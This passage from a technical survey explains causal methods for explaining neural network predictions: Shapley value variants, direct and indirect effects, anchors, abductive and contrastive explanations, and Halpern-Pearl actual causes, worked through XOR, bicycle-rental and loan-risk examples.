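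*Sobol indices* summarise joint effects by dividing the variance of the output among features and groups of features. A feature's first-order index is the share of variance it explains by itself, while its total index also includes the share from every interaction it takes part in (*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, 2021). For XOR, each feature has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, because all of the variance comes from the interaction between the two features.

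Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, also treat a network as an SCM but measure each feature's contribution to the variance. They prove that when the inputs are independent, each group's share is split equally among its members. The two XOR features would therefore get 0.5 each and the noise features 0. These scores identify the features that matter but, unlike an ACE curve, don't show which values raise the output.

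### Inputs that cause other inputs

The ACE calculation assumes that setting one feature leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. This holds if no input causes another, even if the inputs share a hidden cause. Neighbouring pixels, for instance, are similar because they show the same object, but changing one does not change the others. The assumption fails for the flight network, whose predictions become its next inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulated the rest of each flight after every intervention.

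It also fails if the inputs include both education and job role, since education affects which jobs people get. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds connections between inputs, so that a network can also learn effects that pass through other inputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) uses a separate causal model of the inputs to draw curves that include such effects.

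Khademi and Honavar (2020) extended the ACE in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*. They objected that the original method needs access to the network's structure and weights, and instead estimated effects from recorded inputs and outputs. Their objection applies only to the fast approximation, because anyone who can run the network can estimate the ACE itself by direct averaging.

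*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) uses causal effects to correct a network during training. Suppose the training data contain only fit runners who eat a lot. A network might learn that eating more lowers body mass index, and would then make wrong predictions for people who don't run. The method lets an expert specify that eating more should raise the predicted index, or that a feature such as race should have no effect, and penalises the network for departing from this.

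Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, applied the idea to hidden nodes by fixing each node's value in turn and measuring the average effect on an unwanted behaviour. They then adjusted the weights of the 10% of nodes with the largest effects. They tested this repair on three image classifiers that had been tampered with so that a small white square in an image triggered a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The repair cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to below 1%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

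## Attribution when inputs depend on one another

When features are correlated, their Shapley values depend on how we fill in the features not yet known. The two main ways of doing this can give different values even for a model that copies one of its inputs.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model with two inputs, which are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The model uses only the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. We want to explain its output of 1 at the input (1, 1).

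*Conditioning* fills in a missing feature with values that occur alongside the known ones. If $x_2 = 1$, then $x_1$ must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. *Intervening* sets the known feature and draws the missing one independently of it. Setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is 0.5.

| Features known | None | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
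| **Conditioning** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Intervening** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With conditioning, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. With intervention, $x_2$ never adds anything, so $x_1$ has a value of 0.5 and $x_2$ has a value of 0. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

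### The case for intervening

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the second answer explains the model. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number someone enters into the model. A person's income and debt may be linked, but entering a different income doesn't change the debt entered with it. Intervening on one input therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. This argument relies only on the fact that a model's inputs cause its output, so we don't need to know how income and debt affect each other in the world.

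Conditioning gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25 although changing $x_2$ never changes the output. This does not violate the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero only when a feature never adds anything to the value function. With conditioning, learning $x_2$ raises the expected output, which is the value function here.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's scores by conditioning, but their software approximated the scores by treating the features as independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong, and warned other researchers against "improving" the software to match the definition.

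Their experiments add little to this argument. They tested both approaches on linear models, taking each feature's correct score to be its weight times its distance from its mean. Intervening came closer to these scores, but for a linear model the Shapley value from intervening is exactly this formula, so the result follows from how they defined the correct score.

### The case for conditioning

Intervening can require running the model on inputs that never occur. In the example, it requires the output at (0, 1), although the two inputs are always equal. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that on census data intervening can combine "never married" with "husband". A network has not been trained on such combinations, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

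Intervening can give different scores to models that behave identically on all real inputs. For example, three models that return $x_1$, $x_2$ and the product $x_1 x_2$ give the same output whenever the inputs are equal. Conditioning gives both features 0.25 in every case, whereas intervening gives 0.5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. These differences come entirely from the impossible inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

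However, impossible inputs are not always a problem. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that inputs such as teenage grandmothers may not matter to someone who only wants to reconstruct the model's decision boundary. Regulators may even want to know how a deployed model treats unrealistic cases.

Intervening can also hide information that a model gets through proxies. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The model doesn't use body mass index, so intervening gives it a score of zero, but conditioning gives it a non-zero score because it is correlated with features the model does use. An auditor could similarly use conditioning to detect that a lender's network partly reconstructs an applicant's race from other features, although the paper notes that a simple check for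 correlations could also find these proxies.

The researchers tested both approaches on two practical tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers replaced each applicant's features with average values, in order of their scores. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from intervening, because conditioning gave credit to features the model barely used.

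The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, trained a model to predict it, and ranked the genes by score. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 than intervening did, because the model tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group and intervening gave no credit to causal genes the model did not use. But conditioning would also give credit to a gene that only shares a common cause with the response, so a high score is a reason to test a gene but not evidence that it is a cause.

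Intervening therefore shows which inputs the model's output depends on, while conditioning shows which features carry information about that output. Intervening is more useful for the lender's rejected applicant. Conditioning is also harder, since it requires estimating how the missing features are distributed given every possible set of known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each approach as ongoing.

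### Adding a causal graph of the inputs

Neither approach uses information about which features cause which. Frye and colleagues add it by changing the orders over which Shapley values average. Their *asymmetric Shapley values* are

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\big]$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the weight of order $\pi$ and the weights add up to 1. Ordinary Shapley values give every order the same weight. Frye and colleagues usually give weight only to orders in which causes come before their effects, and compute $v$ by conditioning. This breaks the symmetry axiom but preserves the other three.

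Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

This approach resembles that of Janzing and colleagues, but it intervenes on the features in the world. Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes. The scores in the example now depend on why the two inputs are always equal. Each cell gives the score of $x_1$, then that of $x_2$.

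| Why the inputs are equal | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| **$x_1$ causes $x_2$** | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| **$x_2$ causes $x_1$** | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| **Something else causes both** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |

If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values assign the entire attribution to $x_2$, which the model doesn't use. If the inputs instead share a hidden cause, setting $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$, so the causal Shapley value of $x_2$ is zero. Its asymmetric Shapley value is still 0.25, because either feature can come first and conditioning on $x_2$ changes the distribution of $x_1$.

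Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in output when the other features keep their distribution, and the indirect part is the change that comes from the feature's influence on those other features. When $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the 0.25 for $x_1$ is entirely direct and the 0.25 for $x_2$ is entirely indirect.

Bicycle rentals illustrate the method, with season affecting temperature. Suppose a model uses only temperature and predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree. The temperature is 2 degrees below the yearly average on both a day in October and a day in December. October days are normally 2 degrees above that average, and December days are normally 10 degrees below it.

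| | Intervening on inputs | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October** | season 0, temperature −200 | season +100, temperature −300 | season +200, temperature −400 |
| **December** | season 0, temperature −200 | season −500, temperature +300 | season −1,000, temperature +800 |

Intervening on the inputs gives both days the same explanation. The other methods reflect that the temperature was cold for October but mild for December. The asymmetric method credits season with its full effect, while the causal method averages over both orders and credits season with half of that effect.

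Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern with a tree-based model trained on rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 degrees. Intervening on the inputs attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, while causal Shapley values also credited season. They consider the causal attributions closer to how people explain events, but did not test this on users.

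Frye and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, race and native country come before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features. An auditor who looked only at the network's direct use of sex would have missed this.

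*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticises causal Shapley values for including orders that set an effect before its cause, since such orders don't match how the data arise. Heskes and colleagues think that asymmetric scores may be better when events have a clear order in time, but that symmetric scores are much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

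### Direct and indirect effects in a network

Shapley values average over many sets of known features, so they don't measure the effect of changing one feature alone. Reddy and colleagues instead split a feature's average causal effect (ACE) into two parts. To measure the *average direct causal effect*, they change the feature but hold the inputs it influences at their baseline values. To measure the *average indirect causal effect*, they keep the feature at its baseline and give those inputs the values they would have if the feature had changed.

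Their test data have three inputs, $W$, $Z$ and $X$. Leaving out the noise terms, the equations are

$$Z := W/2, \qquad X := -W - Z, \qquad Y := X^3 + \log(Z^2)$$

Suppose $W$ is 0.5 and we raise $Z$ from 0.25 to 0.5. If $X$ stays at −0.75, the logarithm raises $Y$ by 1.39, which is the direct effect. The change in $Z$ also lowers $X$ to −1, and this lowers $Y$ by 0.58, which is the indirect effect. The total effect is +0.81. $W$ has only indirect effects, because it doesn't appear in the equation for $Y$.

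Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this fails when a feature interacts with an input that it influences. Suppose the output is the XOR of $a$ and $b$, and $a$ causes $b$ to have the same value. When $a$ changes from 0 to 1, the direct effect is 1 because the inputs become (1, 0), and the indirect effect is 1 because they become (0, 1). The total effect is 0 because both inputs actually change, and XOR is 0 at (1, 1).

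Reddy and colleagues connect a network's inputs wherever the causal graph has an arrow, and alternate between two training phases. One phase trains the rest of the network on the recorded inputs. The other trains the whole network, including the connections between inputs. In this phase, the network computes each input that has causes in the graph from those causes, and training penalises differences from the recorded value. The resulting effects therefore describe a network built this way, not one already in use.

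On the three-variable data, their estimates of total effects had an average error of 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the original ACE method, 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.26 for causal Shapley values. The last comparison is somewhat unfair because, as they explain in an appendix, computing causal Shapley values also involves intervening on other features, so the values measure something else. For indirect effects alone, their method was slightly better than causal Shapley values on one measure of error (1.67 against 1.72) and slightly worse on another.

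*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds indirect effects to a gradient method that works on existing networks. As the inputs move from the baseline to their actual values, an auxiliary model predicts each feature from its causes. The method attributes the predicted part of a feature's change to those causes and the rest to the feature itself. For the December day above, with average values as the baseline, this gives −1,000 for season and +800 for temperature, the same scores as the asymmetric method. The scores still satisfy the completeness axiom, but a feature that the network ignores can get a non-zero score.

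In tests on simulated data, the method was as accurate as causal Shapley values and reduced running times from hours to minutes. However, Michiels and colleagues gave both methods the true causal equations, so this test doesn't show how well either works when the equations contain errors. A test on cells treated with interferon-β, an immune signalling protein, was more realistic because only an approximate graph was available. The method was better than Integrated Gradients at identifying the regulatory proteins that drove the cells' response.

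### Searching for causes of hidden nodes

CENNET, which Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025) introduced in *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, learns causal relations from data instead of asking the user for a graph. It looks for direct causes of the nodes in the last hidden layer:

1. Run the network on the training data, and sort the input values and node activities into a few categories, such as low, medium and high.
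2. For each node, use a causal search algorithm to find the inputs that remain associated with it whichever other variables are held fixed. Discard the rest as indirect causes or mere correlates.
3. To explain a prediction, take each combination of the selected inputs' values, up to a chosen size, and compute how much more common the node's current activity is among examples with those values.
4. Weight the results by how much each node contributes to the output, add them up and rank the combinations.

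The index used in the last two steps, called *total explanation power*, is

$$\mathrm{TEP}(x_e) = \sum_i w_i n_i \log \frac{P(n_i \mid x_e)}{P(n_i)} + \text{constant}$$

Here $x_e$ is a combination of input values, $n_i$ is the activity of node $i$ (sorted into categories inside the logarithm), and $w_i$ is the node's weight in the output. The sum includes only nodes whose logarithm is positive. Suppose a node is highly active for a third of all applicants but for two thirds of those with low income and high debt. The logarithm is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the node adds 1.5 to the output, it contributes about 1.04 to this combination's attribution.

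Because the index scores combinations directly, it can show when features matter only together. Isozaki and colleagues compared CENNET with LIME, SHAP and two other methods by checking how highly each ranked the variables that directly determined the label. CENNET did about as well as LIME and SHAP when the variables contributed separately, and generally better when they interacted. But for the other methods, the score of a combination was the sum of its members' scores, so a comparison with interaction indices would have been fairer.

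They also generated data from four published causal models, including one for monitoring patients and one for car insurance. CENNET ranked the direct causes higher than the other methods did in seven of ten tests. For example, the causes of whether a car has antilock brakes had an average rank of 8.6 with CENNET and 15.9 with SHAP. In one of the patient-monitoring tests, however, the average rank was 28.3 with CENNET and 7.0 with LIME.

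These tests measure whether a method finds the causes in the data, but the network may use different inputs. The networks were also all small, with hidden layers of 16 and 5 nodes.

CENNET is also limited because it searches recorded activity and doesn't intervene on the network. If two inputs are always equal, neither adds information about a node once the other is known, so neither meets the definition of a direct cause. Running the network at (0, 1) would show which one the network uses. XOR causes a similar problem, since neither input alone is associated with the output. Isozaki and colleagues found in preliminary tests that searching for causes of the output missed some important variables, so they search for causes of hidden nodes instead. This helps only if some hidden nodes respond to each input separately.

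### When the causal graph is wrong

Data alone often can't determine which graph is correct. The three explanations for why $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal predict the same observations but lead to different scores. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes the graph is known, and acknowledges that its scores are sensitive to mistakes in the graph and can also reflect errors in modelling the data.

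Heskes and colleagues measured this sensitivity on XOR. In their data, the two inputs agree slightly more or less often than chance, depending on a setting for the strength of the link. If they agree 55% of the time, their formulas give these scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (0, 0):

| Assumed graph | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| **$x_1$ causes $x_2$** | −0.25, −0.20 | 0, −0.45 |
| **$x_2$ causes $x_1$** | −0.20, −0.25 | −0.45, 0 |

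Reversing the arrow changes each causal Shapley value by 0.05 but moves all the asymmetric credit from one feature to the other. The asymmetric scores don't become more robust as the link gets weaker. Even when the inputs are independent, assuming that $x_1$ comes first changes the scores from −0.25 each to 0 and −0.5. Heskes and colleagues found the same change in networks they trained on samples of 100 examples. Causal Shapley values are more robust here only because the link is weak. When the inputs were always equal, reversing the arrow changed the causal Shapley values from 0.5 and 0 to 0.25 each.

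Missing arrows also cause errors. When Reddy and colleagues removed the connections between inputs from their network, the error in the total effect of $W$ doubled from 0.04 to 0.08. The error for $X$ didn't change, because $X$ doesn't influence any other input.

On real data, such errors can be hard even to detect. To predict cars' fuel consumption, Reddy and colleagues drew a graph from their own knowledge and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. They then used the graph both to build the network and to calculate the "true" effects they judged it against. A mistake in the graph would therefore affect both the estimates and the standard for judging them.

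Learning the causal graph from data can also introduce errors into the attributions. *Causal SHAP* (2025) multiplies each feature's contributions by that feature's estimated share of the total causal effect on the target. A feature with no causal path to the target in the learned graph gets a score of zero, so a missing arrow can remove the whole score of a feature the model relies on heavily.

One partial safeguard is to check how much the scores change under different assumptions. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalises asymmetric Shapley values by giving each feature a weight that makes it tend to come earlier or later in the permitted orders. An analyst can vary one feature's weight and see whether the scores stay stable. In some cases an extreme weight has the same effect as adding an arrow to the graph. But no weight can remove or reverse an arrow,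 so this check can't show how the scores would be affected if an existing arrow pointed the wrong way.

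## Actual causes and sufficient conditions for a single prediction

Attribution scores measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but they don't show whether any feature determined the outcome. If a lender's network refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know which of their details were enough for a refusal, or which change would have got them the loan. Explanations that answer these questions identify sets of features instead of scoring them, and some come with a proof.

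### Rules that almost always hold

A global rule set has to cover every input a network might receive. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, wrote rules for one prediction at a time. They call a rule $A$ an *anchor* for the prediction $f(x)$ if $x$ satisfies the rule and

$$\Pr_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big] \geq \tau$$

Here $z$ is a randomly altered copy of the input that still satisfies the rule. The probability on the left is the rule's *precision*, and its required minimum, $\tau$, was 0.95. A rule's *coverage* is the share of all altered copies that satisfy it. In one example, a model classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was the presence of both "not" and "bad". Replacing the other words with similar ones almost never changed the prediction.

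The search starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies. It tries adding each possible condition, and estimates the precision of each new rule by running the model on altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule. It keeps the ten most precise rules, extends each by another condition, and repeats. Of the rules that reach a precision of 0.95, it returns the one with the highest coverage. It keeps sampling until a rule that passes has at least a 95% chance of truly having the required precision.

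For XOR at $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the rule "$x_1 > 0.5$" has a precision of one half. Adding "$x_2 < 0.5$" raises the precision to 1, so the anchor is the pair of conditions. The search is certain to find it here because there are only ten features and it keeps ten rules. With a hundred features, it would probably drop both $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first round, because a rule about either one alone is no more precise than a rule about a noise feature.

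An anchor can have some exceptions. The trained XOR network makes errors on about one input in thirty. If those errors fall evenly across the four cells, the rule's precision is about 0.97, so it counts as an anchor even though it would fail an exact check.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people who had studied machine learning to predict what models would do on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". On income data, 100% of the predictions people made after seeing one anchor were correct, compared with 68.3% after one LIME explanation. But they made predictions for only 43.1% of cases with the anchor, compared with 89.2% with LIME. After a second explanation, accuracy was about equal. On data about reoffending, accuracy was about equal after one explanation, but after two it was 95.8% with anchors and 72.9% with LIME.

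An anchor can also achieve high precision only by having very low coverage. For a network that predicted reoffending, the average anchor applied to only 1.1% of people. Predictions near a decision boundary need especially long rules. A model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, out of twelve recorded features.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with a precision below 1 can be completely uninformative if the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Such a tree can follow the anchor's rule almost everywhere but make exceptions for any cases we care about. A precision of exactly 1 rules out these exceptions. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers still widely use Anchors as a baseline for attribution methods.

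### Features that fix the prediction

An *abductive explanation* allows no exceptions. It is a minimal set of features that fixes the prediction: while they keep their actual values, no values of the other features can change it. "Minimal" means that dropping any feature from the set would break this guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed such sets for neural networks as follows:

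1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Release one feature, and ask a solver whether any values of the released features would change the prediction.
3. If so, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat this for every feature. The ones that remain fixed form the explanation.

The solver needs the network as a list of equations and inequalities. A node such as $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ becomes

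$$a + b - 1 = h_2 - s, \qquad h_2 \geq 0, \qquad s \geq 0$$

together with a yes-or-no variable that forces either $h_2$ or $s$ to be zero. The solver can then prove that no counterexample exists, which sampling can never do.

The small XOR network from the discussion of average causal effects computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. At (1, 0) its output is 1. If we let $b$ vary, the solver finds that $b = 1$ gives $2 - 2 = 0$, so $b$ must stay fixed. So must $a$, because $a = 0$ also gives 0. Any inputs that the network ignores can vary, so the explanation is again the pair $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Unlike the anchor, it fixes exact values rather than ranges, so it covers fewer inputs.

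The order in which we release features can change which sufficient condition we find. For the earlier applicant, high income and a guarantor were each enough for approval. If we release the income first, we are left with the guarantor alone, and if we release the guarantor first, we are left with the income alone. Both answers are correct and minimal.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. On tables with 9 to 32 features, the explanations contained about 60% of the features on average. For images of handwritten digits, they contained about 64% of the 784 pixels, and each took 53 seconds to compute. When the algorithm released pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it kept mainly those at the bottom. The resulting explanation was logically correct but did not help show why the image looked like a 1 or a 3. When the algorithm started with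 the pixels far from the centre, it produced a different explanation.

Newer methods usually let the other features vary only within a small neighbourhood of the input, which makes sufficiency easier to check. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) also shrink the network by merging nodes that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original output, so any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. This cut computing times by 36% to 56%. They also checked how often the features that Anchors selected were sufficient. The table gives that share and the average time per image.

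| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anchors** | 25%, 0.6 seconds | 3%, 1.2 seconds | 17%, 0.1 seconds |
| **Proved by a solver** | 100%, 2 minutes | 100%, 20 minutes | 100%, 2.8 hours |

Anchors is designed to find conditions that are almost always sufficient for a prediction, so these failures don't show that it works worse than intended. They do show how much weaker such conditions can be than ones that are always sufficient.

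Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) made the search faster with *FAME*, which releases many features at once. Features that are each safe to release alone may not be safe to release together, as with the income and the guarantor, so FAME bounds their joint effect. On one traffic-sign network, its explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for an earlier method. FAME also produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. FAME's bounds are approximate, so it may keep features that an exact solver would release.

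Explanations with hundreds of pixels are hard to read, and restricting the neighbourhood can make an explanation uninformative. If each XOR input can move by only 0.05 from (0.9, 0.2), neither can cross 0.5. The minimal explanation is then the empty set, which is correct but doesn't identify the features that determine the label.

### What was enough and what would have changed it

*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines a *contrastive explanation* as a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they are free to take other values. The two kinds of explanation give different answers for XOR and for the applicant with a high income and a guarantor.

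| | Enough for the prediction | Would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| **XOR at (0.9, 0.2)** | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | $x_1$ alone, or $x_2$ alone |
| **Income or guarantor, with both present** | income alone, or guarantor alone | both together |

Changing either XOR feature flips the label, so we must fix both to guarantee the label. In the loan example, either feature alone guarantees approval, so both must change to prevent it.

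*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that this pattern is general. Every abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from each contrastive explanation, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. If an abductive explanation included no feature from some contrastive explanation, the features in that contrastive explanation would be free to change the prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. A feature that appears in neither kind is irrelevant in this logical sense, but its Shapley value can still be nonzero.

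### The definition of an actual cause

Contrastive explanations treat features as if we could change each one without affecting the others. When inputs influence one another, we also need to decide what happens to the rest. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causes* for structural causal models (SCMs) that does this. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a set of variables $X$ with values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

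1. **It happened.** $X$ had the values $x$, and the outcome occurred.
2. **Changing it could have prevented the outcome.** There are other values $x'$, and a set $W$ of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if $X$ had been $x'$ while every variable in $W$ kept its actual value.
3. **It is minimal.** No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The set $W$, called a *contingency*, may be empty. Holding it fixed helps when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so a test that only removes her throw would not count it as a cause. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a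 cause, because nothing we could hold at its actual value would keep the bottle from breaking if only Billy hadn't thrown.

If no input affects another, holding the others fixed makes no difference, and the actual causes of a prediction are its contrastive explanations. For XOR at (0.9, 0.2), $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore two separate causes.

### Finding the causes of a loan decision

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, applied Halpern's definition to a network whose inputs come from an SCM. In their example, a bank's network estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the bank classifies a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. The five features are all Boolean, meaning that they are either 0 or 1: high income ($X_1$), negative cashflow ($X_2$), high expenses ($X_3$), unsecured exposure ($X_4$)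 and having a guarantor ($X_5$). Background factors alone determine income and the guarantor. The other equations are

$$X_3 := X_1 \oplus U_3$$

$$X_2 := (X_3 \wedge \neg X_1) \oplus U_2$$

$$X_4 := (X_2 \wedge \neg X_5) \oplus U_4$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each $U$ is a background factor that reverses the usual result if it equals 1. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Since $X_2$ and $X_4$ are both the opposite of what their causes normally produce, $U_2$ and $U_4$ must be 1. The network gives the applicant a score of 0.66, which counts as high risk.

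To find the causes, we change one feature at a time. Each other feature either follows its equation or stays at its actual value.

| Change | Effect on other features | New classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Low expenses** | none | low risk (0.41) |
| **Positive cashflow** | exposure becomes unsecured unless we hold it fixed | low risk only if we hold exposure fixed |
| **Unsecured exposure** | none | high risk |
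| **A guarantor** | exposure becomes unsecured unless we hold it fixed | high risk either way |
| **No high income** | can change expenses, cashflow and exposure | high risk in every case |

High expenses and negative cashflow are therefore two separate causes, the second with exposure as its contingency. Larger sets add no further causes. The minimal sufficient set contains both features because both values were needed to guarantee the prediction, even though changing either one could have lowered the risk.

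Trying every case soon becomes impossible. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, held fixed or left to its equation, so $n$ variables allow about $3^n$ combinations. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm checks whole groups of cases, called regions, at once:

1. Take candidate causes in order of size, and skip any that contain a cause already found.
2. Start with one region in which every other variable is undecided between following its equation and staying fixed.
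3. Work out the range of values each variable can take, first through the causal model's equations and then through the network's layers, to get a range for the output.
4. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, discard the region. If it is all below 0.5, the candidate is a cause.
5. If the range crosses 0.5, choose an undecided variable and split the region in two. In one part the variable follows its equation, and in the other it stays fixed. Then repeat from step 3.

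To pass ranges through Boolean equations, the algorithm replaces AND with $ab$ and XOR with $a + b - 2ab$, the same smooth version of XOR used to compare gradient methods. Each expression reaches its largest and smallest values when its inputs are at the ends of their ranges, so checking those endpoints is enough to find both values.

Adding a guarantor shows why splitting helps. Exposure could then be 0 or 1, depending on whether we hold it fixed, and the network's output range is 0.35 to 0.83. That range crosses 0.5, so the algorithm splits on exposure. Both actual cases are high risk, and the algorithm discards them. The 0.35 came from rough bounds or from impossible exposure values between 0 and 1.

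For cashflow, the same split produces one part to discard and one that confirms negative cashflow as a cause. After confirming a cause, the algorithm keeps searching so that it can also report the smallest contingency. Strobel and colleagues note that this gives a score called the *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of variables held fixed in that contingency. High expenses score 1 and negative cashflow scores 1/2.

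Dependencies between inputs can also reduce the number of inputs in a cause. Another high-risk applicant has high expenses, no high income, unsecured exposure, positive cashflow and a guarantor. Changing income alone makes this applicant low risk, because in the causal model a change in income also changes expenses. An analysis that treated the inputs as independent would yield only causes made of two inputs, such as income and expenses.

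### How far the computation reaches

Strobel and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated causal models, with nine runs for each size and a limit of 180 seconds per run. It found every minimal cause in all runs with up to 28 variables, where there can be 23 trillion combinations to consider. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Exhaustive search handled only up to 20 variables, and it found the same causes whenever both methods finished.

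Network size mattered much less. With ten variables, increasing the number of hidden nodes from 96 to 8,160 barely changed the running time. But even the largest of these networks is tiny compared with a modern language model, and a prompt has far more than 28 words.

In a case study, Strobel and colleagues used data from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. They trained a network to flag households whose eligibility decisions might contain errors, and used the programme's regulations to build a causal model with 20 Boolean variables. Ten variables recorded facts, such as whether a household had a disabled member. The other ten, such as whether the household passed the assets test, followed from these facts by rule.

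The flagged households in the test data had 11 different profiles. The median number of causes per profile was 23 with the causal model and 50 with the 20 inputs treated as independent. Strobel and colleagues classed 14.9% of the causes from the independent analysis as spurious, because changing them no longer removed the flag once the ten derived variables followed their rules.

That test is stricter than the definition of an actual cause, which allows us to hold other variables fixed. Negative cashflow would fail it in the loan example, although it is an actual cause there. Every cause from the independent analysis must contain an actual cause, since holding all the other variables fixed gives the input that the analysis tested. The 14.9% is better read as the share of changes that would not work if the derived variables responded normally. This matters to a caseworker, who can't change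 a household's income while keeping the result of its income test the same.

The network was a weak predictor, with an accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 60.3% for always guessing the more common answer. The causes explain why the network flagged a household, but they may have little to do with whether there was an error.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that the algorithm finds every minimal cause assumes that the causal model is correct. Strobel and colleagues take the model as given, but small choices in it can change the answer. In the loan example, $U_4 = 1$ reverses the usual link between cashflow and exposure, so improving the applicant's cashflow creates unsecured exposure, which seems odd. If $U_4 = 1$ prevented exposure instead, improving cashflow would lower the risk without any contingency, and negative cashflow would have a responsibility of 1.

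Adding variables to a model can change the causes too. In Halpern's example, a forest fire follows a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough to start it. The lightning and the match together form one cause. But if the model also includes whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause by themselves. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful.

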